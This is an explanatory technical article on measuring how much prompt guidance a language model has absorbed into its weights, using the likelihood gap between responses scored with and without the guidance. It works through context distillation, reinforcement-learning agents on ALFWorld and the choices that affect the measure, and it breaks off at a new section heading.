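# Measuring how much prompt guidance a language model has absorbed into its weights, by comparing likelihoods with and without the guidance

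## Guidance in the prompt and guidance in the weights

A language model is a program that continues text, and people can change how it does so by writing guidance into the prompt or by training the model. The prompt is the text that comes before the model's response. Guidance in it can be rules, hints, a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of every conversation) or a written skill (a short description of how to do some kind of task). Training alters the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Guidance in the prompt works at once but stops working when someone deletes it, while a change in the weights stays. Since 2021, researchers have trained models to behave without guidance as they first did with it. Measuring how much of the guidance has moved into the weights is harder. One way is to compare the probability the model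 gives the same response with and without the guidance in the prompt.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores into a text-based benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which the player reads a description of a room and types commands such as going to a shelf or opening a drawer. It has six types of task, among them heating an object and putting it somewhere, with 3,553 tasks for training, 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in new ones. The object is often inside a closed drawer or cabinet. Suppose the player is an agent, a language model that works through a task by issuing commands, and its prompt contains the rule "open and check closed containers before you search elsewhere". The agent opens the drawer. Without the rule it may walk past, but after enough training it may open the drawer even when the rule is absent. The command "open drawer 1"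 is the same text whether or not the rule is there, so an observer who sees only the command cannot tell whether the prompt or the weights produced it.

### Token probabilities, likelihood and divergence

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each of its n tokens:

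P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the command "open drawer 1" consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole command has probability 0.36. For a response of several hundred tokens the product becomes very small, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus that sum, here divided by the number of tokens so that length alone does not raise it. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A lower NLL means a more probable response, and zero would mean that the model gave every token probability one. The three-token command has an NLL of 0.34 nats per token. If deleting the rule cuts the probability of "open" from 0.5 to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the NLL rises to 0.88.

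Ordinary training also lowers the negative log-likelihood (NLL). In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) describe standard fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new text) as minimising the summed negative log-probability of each token given the ones before it. A model should therefore have a low NLL on any text that resembles its training data, whatever else it has learned.

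An evaluator can score an existing response without having the model generate any text. In this method, called teacher forcing, the evaluator feeds in the response, records the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and continues from that token even if the model would have chosen another. This takes little compute and allows an exact comparison of one response under two prompts, or at two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from different points in training). Because the text is fixed, an agent that would have gone wrong at the second step still gets a score for the tenth, computed as if it had done everything right until then.

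NLL is computed for one text at a time, whereas KL divergence compares two whole distributions over texts. It is the average, over texts drawn from the first distribution, of each text's log probability under the first minus its log probability under the second. It is zero only if the distributions are equal, and swapping them can change the result. For example, suppose the agent opens the drawer half the time with the rule in its prompt and one time in ten without it, and otherwise moves on. The divergence is 0.51 nats when texts are drawn from the guided distribution and 0.37 nats when they are drawn from the unguided one.

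### Why move guidance out of the prompt

The oldest reason to move guidance from the prompt into the weights is efficiency. A prompt takes up room in the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can process at once, and processing it takes computation and memory on every call. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, measured an extreme case. Answering a question about a document of 128,000 tokens took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory with the document in the prompt, and less than 50 megabytes once its content was in the weights. For short, fixed prompts the saving is smaller than it looks, because providers can store the processed prompt between calls, as Shin, Ji and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Generative Prompt Internalization*. A stored prompt still takes up room in the window. Its influence also weakens over a long conversation, a problem that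 Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) set out to fix in *Prompt Baking*.

Agents with written skills also usually need a skill library and a retrieval step to pick the relevant skills, and that step sometimes picks the wrong ones. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also objects that with such an agent, "competence resides in the context, not in the model". Some evidence comes from *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents with a skill library that stays in use at deployment. *PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later tested this method on ALFWorld with and without the skills. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) solved 71.9% of the tasks with skills in its prompt and 47.4% without them, while a model with 7 billion parameters dropped only from 91.4% to 84.8%. Keeping the skills more than doubled the text processed at both sizes, from about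 17,700 to 45,600 tokens for the smaller model.

### Internalisation and context distillation

The usual word for the transfer is internalisation. Charakorn and colleagues describe it informally as putting information into a model's parameters so that the model can access it later, and then give a formal version. Let c be the guidance, x a query and y a response that the original model writes with c in its prompt. Internalisation is the search for new weights that minimise, on average over many queries and responses,

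KL( P_original(y | x, c) ‖ P_new(y | x) )

When the search succeeds, the new model behaves "as if c were provided in context". Averaging over many queries matters because a model fitted to only one could learn that answer and little else. The new model is compared with a fixed target, the original model with the guidance. Below, internalisation means a change in the weights, produced by such a process, that makes the model behave without the guidance as it did with it.

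The objective comes from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), who called the procedure context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their prompt of fourteen sample conversations, about 4,600 words long, made a model act as a polite and helpful assistant, and they wanted the same behavior without the prompt. Fine-tuning on the prompt would have had a different effect, which they illustrate with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt gives very high probability to 64 as the next number, whereas a model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common and does not start its next text with 64. So they trained the model to reproduce, without the prompt, the probabilities it had assigned with the prompt. On many of their tests, though not all, this worked about as well as the prompt, and human raters preferred the prompted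 model only about 53% of the time.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to task instructions and step-by-step reasoning. In one experiment, the model saw only the raw input, without being told what the task was, and scored 9.0 on a measure of overlap with the reference answers. With instructions, it scored 43.4. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without instructions, keeping about three quarters of the improvement they gave while processing 11.1 times fewer tokens. The gain after distillation almost certainly came from training on the guided responses, since the model had no other way to learn what the task was.

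Bhargava and colleagues treated the transfer as a matter of degree. Their training minimises the KL divergence token by token on responses sampled from the prompted model, and stopping it early leaves a "half-baked" model that shows the prompted behaviour more weakly. After baking in an instruction to be always sad, they asked for seven words beginning with C and coloured each token by its negative log-likelihood under the original model with the prompt. Without the prompt, the model produced cheerful words that were improbable by this measure before training, and gloomy, more probable words after it. Prompting a baked model with the same instruction again often strengthened the behaviour further, so a prompt can still have an effect after training has copied it into the weights.

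Shin and colleagues worried that a model trained only to imitate guided responses never learns what the guidance contains. They therefore also trained it to write out the prompt and a reason why its behaviour should change. On a task of operating a computer by text commands, the trained model without the prompt matched the original model with it, though both completed only 25 of 144 tasks (17.4%). On two web tasks, the trained model kept about 82% of the prompted performance. For comparison, they fine-tuned a model with the prompt always present and tested it without the prompt. It scored zero on all three tasks, so training with guidance present does not guarantee that the model absorbs any of it. Including the prompt in a random half of the training examples worked far better.

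### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

In 2026 much of the work moved from imitation to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. Older methods needed a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead values each attempt only relative to the others from the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

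If a model makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Written skills help a weak agent succeed occasionally, which gives training some successes to reinforce. In SkillRL, a second model writes the skills based on successful and failed attempts, and each skill has a name, a principle and a condition for applying it.

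The methods differ mainly in how they remove skills from the prompt. Lu and colleagues reduce the number of permitted skills to zero on a fixed schedule, and discard a skill earlier if the agent does no better with it than without it. Shi and colleagues expand, change or shrink the guidance according to the agent's success rate. In *SIRI* (2026), the same model is both teacher and student. It acts with skills in its prompt, then learns to reproduce selected actions without them, which is close to context distillation. *SKILLC* (2026) pairs attempts at the same task with and without skills, and uses the difference in success to direct credit towards the attempts without skills.

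By the practical standard, this can work very well. Removing the guidance barely changed the share of ALFWorld tasks that Shi and colleagues' agents solved. The smaller model solved 79.1% with the guidance and 80.7% without it, and the larger model solved 90.0% with it and 89.3% without it.

### What unguided success leaves open

Such figures do not prove internalisation, because an agent can also learn by trial and error during training, for example that drawers are worth opening. *SkillScaffold* (2026) picks out training tasks on which skills helped at an early checkpoint, tests later checkpoints on the same tasks without skills, and takes the improvement as evidence that the strategies in the skills have passed into the weights. But the agent kept training between those checkpoints, and agents improve in training even without skills. In the results that Xia and colleagues list for ALFWorld,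 a 7-billion-parameter model solves 14.8% of the tasks before training and 77.6% after plain GRPO, which involves no written guidance at any stage.

Reinforcement learning also fits the definition poorly, because the trained model can behave differently from the original model with guidance, which is supposed to be the target. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model with skills in its prompt solved 23.8% of the ALFWorld tasks before training. After training, it solved 87.9% without any skills in its prompt. Some of the difference may be absorbed guidance, but a good deal of it must be competence that the skills alone never gave the model.

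Models occasionally cite absorbed guidance in their output. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) documents agents that cite named policies or prompt instructions that do not appear in their input. This is good evidence that the wording of the guidance reached the weights, but it does not show whether the guidance helped, since an agent can cite a rule and still fail the task, or follow the rule without citing it.

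Success without the prompt shows that the model can act, but not where the ability came from. To measure how much guidance the weights have absorbed, Shi and colleagues use the likelihood gap, which compares how likely the same response is under the same weights with and without the guidance in the prompt.

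## How the likelihood gap is calculated and what it means

The likelihood gap is a response's negative log-likelihood (NLL) without the guidance minus its NLL with it. A large gap means the model assigns the response a much higher probability when the prompt includes the guidance. Calculating the gap requires scoring each response twice and no new training, but the evaluator needs access to the model's token probabilities.

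### The procedure and the formula

1. Run the model on some tasks with the guidance in its prompt, and save each response together with the prompt that came before it.
2. Freeze this set of scored responses, so that every later measurement uses the same text.
3. Load a checkpoint and score each token of each response by teacher forcing, with the guidance in the prompt.
4. Delete the guidance, leave the rest of the prompt as it was, and score the same tokens again under the same checkpoint.
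5. Average the two sets of scores over all tokens and subtract the guided average from the unguided one.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at later checkpoints and see whether the gap narrows.

In step 4, the evaluator has to remove only the guidance. When Shi and colleagues test agents without skills, they delete the whole skills block, including its heading, and keep the task description, the history, the current observation and the command format. Deleting text also shortens the prompt, which might itself affect the probabilities. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024), a study of machine translation, compares the correct context with random tokens instead, and the same control would work for guidance.

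Write θ for the weights at a checkpoint, c for the guidance, x for the rest of the prompt and N for the total number of scored tokens. With the sums running over every token of every scored response, the formula that Shi and colleagues use is

NLL_unguided(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log P_θ(token | x, earlier tokens)

NLL_guided(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log P_θ(token | x, c, earlier tokens)

gap(θ) = NLL_unguided(θ) − NLL_guided(θ)

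Because N counts tokens and not responses, a response of 300 tokens has a hundred times the weight of a three-token command.

Translation researchers used the same subtraction earlier, to find out whether a system uses the sentences around the one it is translating. German, for example, has three words for "it", and the right one depends on a noun that may be in the previous sentence. In *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) measured the NLL of human translations with and without the surrounding sentences, and subtracted the first from the second. They used the same model for both measurements, because a difference between two models could come from architecture, training or even the random seed. The model also has to work without context, so they trained it with varying amounts of context. *When Does Translation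 Require Context?* (2021) later applied the measure to single sentences and words.

Fernandes and colleagues tested whether the likelihood gap tracks what people mean by using context. For sentences that a system could mistranslate without context, they correlated each sentence's gap with whether the model chose the right translation with context and the wrong one without it. With one sentence of context, the correlations were between 0.21 and 0.37, so the gap reflects context use to some degree but is a poor guide to any single case.

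### A three-token example

Suppose the guidance is the rule "look in the cabinets first" and the scored response is the command "open cabinet 2", which has three tokens.

| Token | Guided | Unguided, before training | Unguided, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| cabinet | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| whole command | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.1875 |

Before training, the rule makes the command six times as probable (0.36 against 0.06). The gap is therefore ln 6 = 1.79 nats for the whole command, or 0.60 nats per token. The word "cabinet" contributes 1.39 nats and "open" contributes 0.41. The cabinet number adds nothing because the rule does not specify which cabinet to open.

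After training, the unguided probabilities of the first two tokens have risen. If the guided probabilities have not changed, the ratio is now 1.92 and the gap is 0.65 nats, or 0.22 per token, which is 64% smaller than before training.

Shi and colleagues describe the gap as the likelihood gain "contributed by skill-conditioned RL training" (RL is reinforcement learning). Their formula measures something else. Both of its terms use the same weights and differ only in the prompt, so the gap is the gain from having the skill in the prompt. On their description, successful training should make the gap large, yet they read a smaller gap as success (theirs shrank by 38.3% in 50 training steps), and that reading fits the formula. The gain from training is a comparison of two checkpoints under one prompt. In the example, training made the unguided command 3.1 times as probable, a gain of 0.38 nats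 per token. The gap fell by exactly that amount, but only because the guided probabilities did not move. In general,

fall in the gap = fall in unguided NLL − fall in guided NLL

A model can learn a great deal without narrowing the gap if its guided and unguided NLLs fall by the same amount. The gap can also narrow while unguided NLL stays the same, if guided NLL rises. Publishing only the gap therefore hides how each NLL changed.

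### The gap as a difference between two divergences

Averaged over many responses, the gap has a precise meaning, which depends on where the responses came from. Let q be the distribution that produced them, G the model's current distribution over responses with guidance, and U its current distribution without. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, use a standard identity to measure how close a prompt brings a model to a task: the expected NLL of responses from q is the entropy of q (its own average NLL) plus the KL divergence from q to the model. Applied to the same responses under both prompts, and with NLL summed over each response, this gives

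expected unguided NLL = entropy of q + KL(q ‖ U)

expected guided NLL = entropy of q + KL(q ‖ G)

expected gap = KL(q ‖ U) − KL(q ‖ G)

The entropy cancels, so the evaluator needs samples from q but not their probabilities under q. The result also applies to whole episodes of a game. The game's replies to the same commands are equally probable with and without the guidance, so their probabilities cancel too.

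#### Fresh responses from the guided model

If the evaluator samples new responses from the guided model at every checkpoint, q equals G and KL(q ‖ G) is zero. The average gap is then KL(G ‖ U), which cannot be negative. In the earlier example, where the drawer is opened half the time with the rule and one time in ten without it, the average gap is 0.51 nats.

An expected gap of zero means that putting the guidance back in the prompt no longer changes the model's output. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this property context invariance in *When Context Returns* and consider it necessary for successful internalisation. It is not sufficient, because a model that ignores its guidance is also context-invariant.

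A small divergence also limits how much the guidance can change the model's behavior. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can differ between the two prompts by at most the square root of half the divergence. Wang and colleagues apply the inequality to KL(U ‖ G), but it holds in both directions. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, adding the guidance can change the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. The bound uses the total divergence over the response, not the average per token. In a 200-token response, a gap of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats, which raises the bound to 100 percentage points, a limit that any change in the success rate would satisfy.

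The true average gap is never negative, but an estimate of it can be. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that an exact calculation would have to sum over infinitely many possible texts, so researchers sample some and average the log-ratios. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. In the drawer example, an evaluator who samples two responses has a one in four chance of seeing the agent move on in both, which gives an estimate of −0.59 nats. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell also sample texts, but at each position they compute the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. Their estimate is never noisier and takes no more computation, because the model produces all those probabilities anyway.

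The averaging method also affects the result. Suppose the response that opens the drawer is 20 tokens long and the one that moves on is 4. Dividing the total gap by the total number of tokens, as Shi and colleagues do, gives an expected 0.04 nats per token. Dividing each response's gap by that response's length before averaging gives −0.03, because it puts too much weight on the short response, which the rule makes less probable. The result is then no longer a KL divergence.

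KL(G ‖ U) also heavily penalises the unguided agent for rarely doing things that the guided agent does often. Suppose the guided agent opens a drawer half the time and a cabinet half the time, while the unguided agent has learned to open the drawer 99% of the time and the cabinet 1% of the time. KL(G ‖ U) is then 1.61 nats, but KL(U ‖ G) is only 0.64 nats, because everything the unguided agent does is also common under guidance. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) train the unguided model on its own responses to minimise KL(U ‖ G), usually with a frozen guided model as the target. They chose this direction partly because minimising KL(G ‖ U), the usual choice, pushes a small model to spread its probability over everything the guided model might write. A model trained their way could settle on one good method out of several, and a gap measured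 on guided responses would then understate how much it had changed.

#### Responses frozen at an earlier checkpoint

The procedure above keeps the responses fixed, so at later checkpoints q is no longer the current guided model and both divergences can be nonzero. Selecting responses also makes q differ from the guided model. Shi and colleagues kept only successful attempts, so their q differed from the start.

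A clear advantage of frozen responses is that a fall in their unguided NLL equals the fall in KL(q ‖ U), because the entropy of q is constant. If q is the original model with guidance, this KL is exactly the quantity that Charakorn and colleagues minimise in their definition of internalisation. However, ordinary familiarity with the game's text also lowers unguided NLL. Subtracting guided NLL is meant to cancel this effect, and does so to the extent that familiarity lowers both NLLs equally.

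The subtraction has a drawback: the gap now also depends on how far the guided model has moved from where it started. In the drawer example, half of the frozen responses open the drawer, and the expected gap is 0.51 nats at the start. Suppose training makes the agent follow the rule more strictly, so that it opens the drawer nine times in ten with the rule instead of five, and still one time in ten without it. The expected gap on the old responses falls to zero because G and U are now equally far from q, even though the agent's behaviour without the rule hasn't changed and the rule has a stronger effect than before. If unguided behaviour also improves, to six times in ten, the gap becomes −0.49 nats.

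A negative gap on frozen responses means that the old guided responses are more probable under the current model without the guidance than with it. This can occur without a mistake or bad luck in sampling. A zero gap on frozen responses does not establish context invariance, which an evaluator can test only with fresh responses.

### The gap as a measure of information

Information theory gives another reading. The pointwise mutual information between two things is the logarithm of how much more probable one becomes once the other is known. For guidance and a response to a given task, it would be

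log P(y | x, c) − log P(y | x)

which has the same form as the gap for one response, before dividing by length. Takase, Oyama and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, score fixed responses with and without their prompts and read the difference in this way. They add a condition. The reading is exact only if the probability without the prompt is the true marginal, meaning the average over all the prompts that might have been there. They approximate it by leaving the user's message empty.

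The condition can make a large difference for guidance. Suppose half of all prompts contain the cabinet rule and the rest contain no rule. The marginal probability of "open cabinet 2" is then the average of 0.36 and 0.06, which is 0.21, and the pointwise mutual information is 0.54 nats, not 1.79. The gap is exactly the log of a likelihood ratio, which here is 0.36/0.06, or 6. An observer who gave even odds that the rule was in the prompt should therefore raise them to six to one after seeing the command. When the gap for a response reaches zero, the observer can learn nothing from that response about whether the rule was in the prompt.

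*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the true marginal. It compares a response's probability under the set of principles that produced it with its average probability under many different sets. It trains the model to increase this gap, so that responses depend more on whichever principles are in the prompt. After three rounds, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 66% of comparisons on ordinary requests and 77% on harmful ones. Internalisation instead makes responses depend less on the prompt, so a low gap is good if the developer wants a model that behaves in one fixed way and bad if they want one that follows new instructions.

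Wenliang and colleagues show that, even with the true marginal, the expected gain from a prompt equals the mutual information minus a penalty for how far the model's prompted predictions are from the actual distribution of the text. So clear and relevant guidance will raise the likelihood little if the model uses it badly.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, build a measure around this limit. If someone encrypts a text, ordinary mutual information stays the same, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a real model can no longer use what the text contains. Their pointwise V-information counts only what a given family of models, V, can use:

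PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g′ is a model fine-tuned to predict the answer y from the input x, and g is one fine-tuned to predict y from an empty input. The logarithms are base 2, so the result is in bits. The gap of 1.79 nats in the example would be 2.58 bits. The likelihood gap has the same structure, with guidance in place of the input. Even a good rule would have a gap near zero if it were written in a language the model cannot read.

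A single PVI value can be negative, for instance on a mislabelled example, but the true average cannot, because a model fine-tuned with the input could always learn to ignore it and do as well as one fine-tuned without it. The average likelihood gap can be negative, though, because nobody retrains the model for either prompt. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of PVI that is closer to the likelihood gap. This version gives one unchanged model two prompts, one containing worked examples and the other only their answers. With a 175-billion-parameter model on a test of logical inference, the average was 2.57 bits where the model answered correctly and −3.60 bits where it answered wrongly. Values for the same items under different sets of examples had an average correlation of 0.55, and a single value is hard to interpret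 without comparing it with others.

*On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* rejects comparing the size of the translation measure across models with different numbers of parameters, because that number itself affects the probabilities. It relies mainly on the sign instead. Checkpoints of one model avoid this problem because they have the same number of parameters, but training also changes the probabilities. A gap of 0.2 nats may not mean the same thing after training has made the model more confident about everything.

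### What the usual reading assumes

The formula says how much the guidance in the prompt adds to the probability of certain texts at one checkpoint. To conclude from a narrowing gap that guidance has moved into the weights, one has to assume the following:

- The scored responses are typical of guided behaviour, and the tokens that dominate the average are ones the guidance affects.
- The gap narrows because unguided NLL falls, and not because the model has stopped responding to the guidance.
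- Training moves the unguided probabilities in the direction in which the guidance would have moved them.
- The same training without any guidance would have narrowed the gap by less. General improvement can narrow it too, because a guided probability that is already 0.9 has little room to rise.
- A model that gives high probability to guided responses when it reads them also behaves that way when it writes its own.

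## Which responses and which tokens to score

To measure the gap, an evaluator has to choose whose responses to score, how to sample them, which tokens to count and how to average the results. Each choice can change the size of the gap, and sometimes its sign, even if the weights stay the same.

### Frozen and fresh responses

The evaluator should save the tokens of each frozen response, not only its text, to keep the response identical at every checkpoint, since tokenizing the text again may produce different tokens. The training method in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) scores the recorded tokens for this reason. It also limits each response's length in advance so that the response fits in the context window after the longer of the two prompts.

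Late in training, frozen responses may be text that the model would no longer write under either prompt. Fresh responses reflect the current model, but they can change for reasons unrelated to the guidance. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), fine-tuning a reasoning model on short answers cut its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. If guidance had the same total effect on a response before and after, the gap per token would rise by 41% simply because responses were shorter. A reasonable compromise is to follow the trend on a frozen set and draw fresh responses at the first and last checkpoints.

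At least some of the responses should come from the guided model. In *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model with 4 billion parameters to call itself EdgeRunner AI, a name it never gave without an identity paragraph in its prompt. Training on responses that the model wrote without that paragraph had no effect. When they included the paragraph in the prompt for half of the responses, the trained model gave the name in 52% to 67% of its answers to direct questions, depending on the variant. Scoring only unguided responses would have the same flaw, because the name would never occur in them and the evaluator could not see its probability rise.

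### Keeping only successful responses

Keeping only successful attempts, as Shi and colleagues did, makes sense if the aim is to see whether the agent has absorbed what works. But this ties the gap to the success rate. Let s_G be the current model's success rate on a task with guidance and s_U its rate without. The probability of a successful attempt is the success rate times the attempt's share of all successes, so for a set q that contains only successes,

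expected gap = KL(q ‖ U_success) − KL(q ‖ G_success) + ln(s_G / s_U)

where G_success and U_success are the model's distributions over successful attempts with and without guidance. If the agent solves the task 20% of the time with guidance and 5% without, the last term is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Training that raises unguided success to 20% and leaves guided success alone removes this term, whether or not the agent has absorbed any guidance. In an attempt of 2,000 tokens, however, the term comes to less than 0.001 nats per token, so it has little effect on an average over tokens.

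A bigger problem is that a response may succeed without any help from the guidance. In *AutoMaster*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a large model solve tasks with written skills in its prompt, to produce training examples for smaller models. For 79% to 91% of the examples they selected from command-line and web-search tasks, the large model had also solved the same task without the skills. The guided and unguided attempts differed in how the model worked. In one task, the model had to repair a data pipeline that sometimes froze. Both repairs processed all 100 records, but only the guided model also tested its repair with other numbers of parallel workers. Filtering by success cannot distinguish such attempts. It also keeps successful guided attempts in which the agent ignored its guidance, and these may have almost no likelihood gap even before training.

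### Temperature and truncation

Programs often sample from a sharpened version of the model's probabilities. A temperature T below 1 makes probable tokens more probable. With two possible tokens, one of which has probability p, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, give the new probability as

p′ = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Shi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.4 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-p sampling at this setting draws each token only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 95%.

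Suppose the agent opens the drawer with probability 0.8 when guided and 0.4 when unguided, and otherwise moves on. The KL divergence from guided to unguided is 0.33 nats. Sampling at a temperature of 0.4 raises the guided probability of opening the drawer from 0.8 to 0.97, and top-p then discards the alternative. The agent therefore opens the drawer in every scored response, and the average gap is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, twice the true divergence. Sharpened sampling can also underestimate the divergence. If the probabilities are 0.6 guided and 0.9 unguided, the divergence is 0.31 nats, but the average gap is only 0.07 nats.

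To interpret the result as a KL divergence, an evaluator should therefore sample at temperature 1 without truncation. Applying the same truncation when scoring would not help, because the unguided model's truncation could discard a token that the guided model sampled, giving that token zero probability and an infinite NLL.

### Reasoning, actions and references to the guidance

Many agents write reasoning before each command. Full-response scoring counts both, while action-only scoring counts only the command. For their main result, Shi and colleagues scored the full response, including the markers around the reasoning and the command. They used action-only scores as a secondary check.

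When a model reasons with guidance in its prompt, it often refers to that guidance. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model consults its skill to decide that a script needs no permission change, because another program will run it. In another, it cites a grammar from the skill to work out how to group the parts of an arithmetic expression. A model could learn both lessons completely and still be unlikely to mention the skill when it isn't in the prompt. If the first token of such a reference has a probability of 0.5 with the skill and 0.001 without, it contributes 6.2 nats to the gap. Part of the gap can therefore remain after the model has learned the behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest that the missing context may also explain why their smaller models learned less from these responses when the training prompts left out the skills.

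Training can also close this part of the gap by making the model more likely to mention material it doesn't have. The models in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when their prompt contained no text, a phrase they had picked up from guided responses. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training loss largely stopped this. *GATES* (2026) describes a stricter filter, which drops questions and guided responses that mention a document the trained model will not see. An evaluator could filter scored responses in the same way, but a search for words like "skill" would miss reasoning that repeats the guidance without naming it, such as "I should look in the cabinets first". Removing every response that echoes the guidance would leave mostly the responses that the guidance influenced least.

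Action-only scoring excludes the references from the average, but they remain in the model's input. Under teacher forcing, the model reads the guided reasoning before it scores the command. If that reasoning ends with a decision to open cabinet 2, the command might have a probability of 0.99 with the rule in the prompt and 0.97 without it. The gap is then 0.02 nats, even for a model that has absorbed nothing and would have searched elsewhere after its own reasoning. The evaluator could instead score the command after reasoning that the model writes without the rule. Earlier commands also reveal the rule, because an agent that has just opened three cabinets will probably open a fourth.

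### Averaging over tokens, responses and tasks

Suppose guidance raises the probability of one token from 0.1 to 0.8 in a response of 200 tokens and changes nothing else. That token may decide whether the agent finds the object, but its gap of ln 8 = 2.08 nats adds only 0.01 nats per token to the average. The reference to a skill in the example above would add 0.03, three times as much. A shift of 0.01 nats in each routine token would change the average as much as the decisive token does.

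Veličković and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for models that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model of a common type copies every prefix of an infinite string correctly and with near-certainty, it copies some other long strings wrongly even though their average NLL is close to zero. A single wrong digit makes the copy wrong, but it adds less to the average as the string gets longer.

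One remedy is to score only the tokens that depend on the context. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes LongPPL, a version of perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL) that does this for long documents. LongPPL finds these tokens by comparing predictions from long and short contexts, much as the likelihood gap compares two prompts. Across models, LongPPL correlates well with performance on long-document tasks, while ordinary perplexity does not. This advantage may not hold for shorter texts. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares ways of reasoning step by step, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

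Lazaridis and colleagues tested which tokens carry the guidance by calculating the gap for each token and training separately on tokens that the identity paragraph made more probable, tokens it made less probable, and tokens whose log-probability it changed by at most 0.1 nats. The model learned its new name only when trained on the more probable tokens, and it then gave that name in half of its answers. The more probable tokens were about two thirds of all tokens, so the useful ones were not obviously rare. But those with small positive gaps were also in the group that changed by at most 0.1 nats, and training on that group taught the model nothing, so the model probably learned mostly from tokens with larger positive gaps.

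The same selection failed when the guidance was a worked solution to a maths problem. Training on tokens with positive gaps cut the model's score on a competition test from 53.1% to 38.3%. Lazaridis and colleagues think many of these tokens gave away the answer or committed to it too early. A large gap on a token therefore shows only that the guidance helped predict it, and the model may have copied it from the prompt.

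A few tokens do not always account for the whole effect. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few words. Those words accounted for more of the difference in perplexity than other tokens did, but rarely for all of it, and for at most half in two grammar tasks. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the preceding context made more than 40% of tokens more predictable in almost all settings. The spread of token gaps is therefore worth publishing along with the average. An evaluator who also scores a subset of tokens should choose it before looking at later checkpoints. Otherwise, they may pick tokens that happened to move the right way.

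The averaging method can matter as much as the choice of tokens. Suppose the scored set has three responses to task A, each 200 tokens long with a total gap of 2 nats, and one response to task B, 20 tokens long with a total gap of 4 nats. Suppose training then closes the gap on task B and leaves the gap on task A unchanged.

| Averaging method | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens pooled | 0.016 | 0.010 | 40% |
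| Mean per token in each response, then across responses | 0.058 | 0.008 | 87% |
| Mean per token in each response, then by task | 0.105 | 0.005 | 95% |
| Total for each response, then by task | 3.0 | 1.0 | 67% |

The last method gives an average that can still be read as a KL divergence, and it stops a task with many saved responses from dominating. In the pooled average that Shi and colleagues use, 16 of the 24 scored attempts came from the same game. *ATOMSD* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) chooses one token from each action and counts every action once, whatever its length. With any of these averages, responses to the same task are not independent, so the evaluator should estimate error by resampling whole tasks, as Chen and colleagues do for their benchmark scores.

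### Following the guidance in other words

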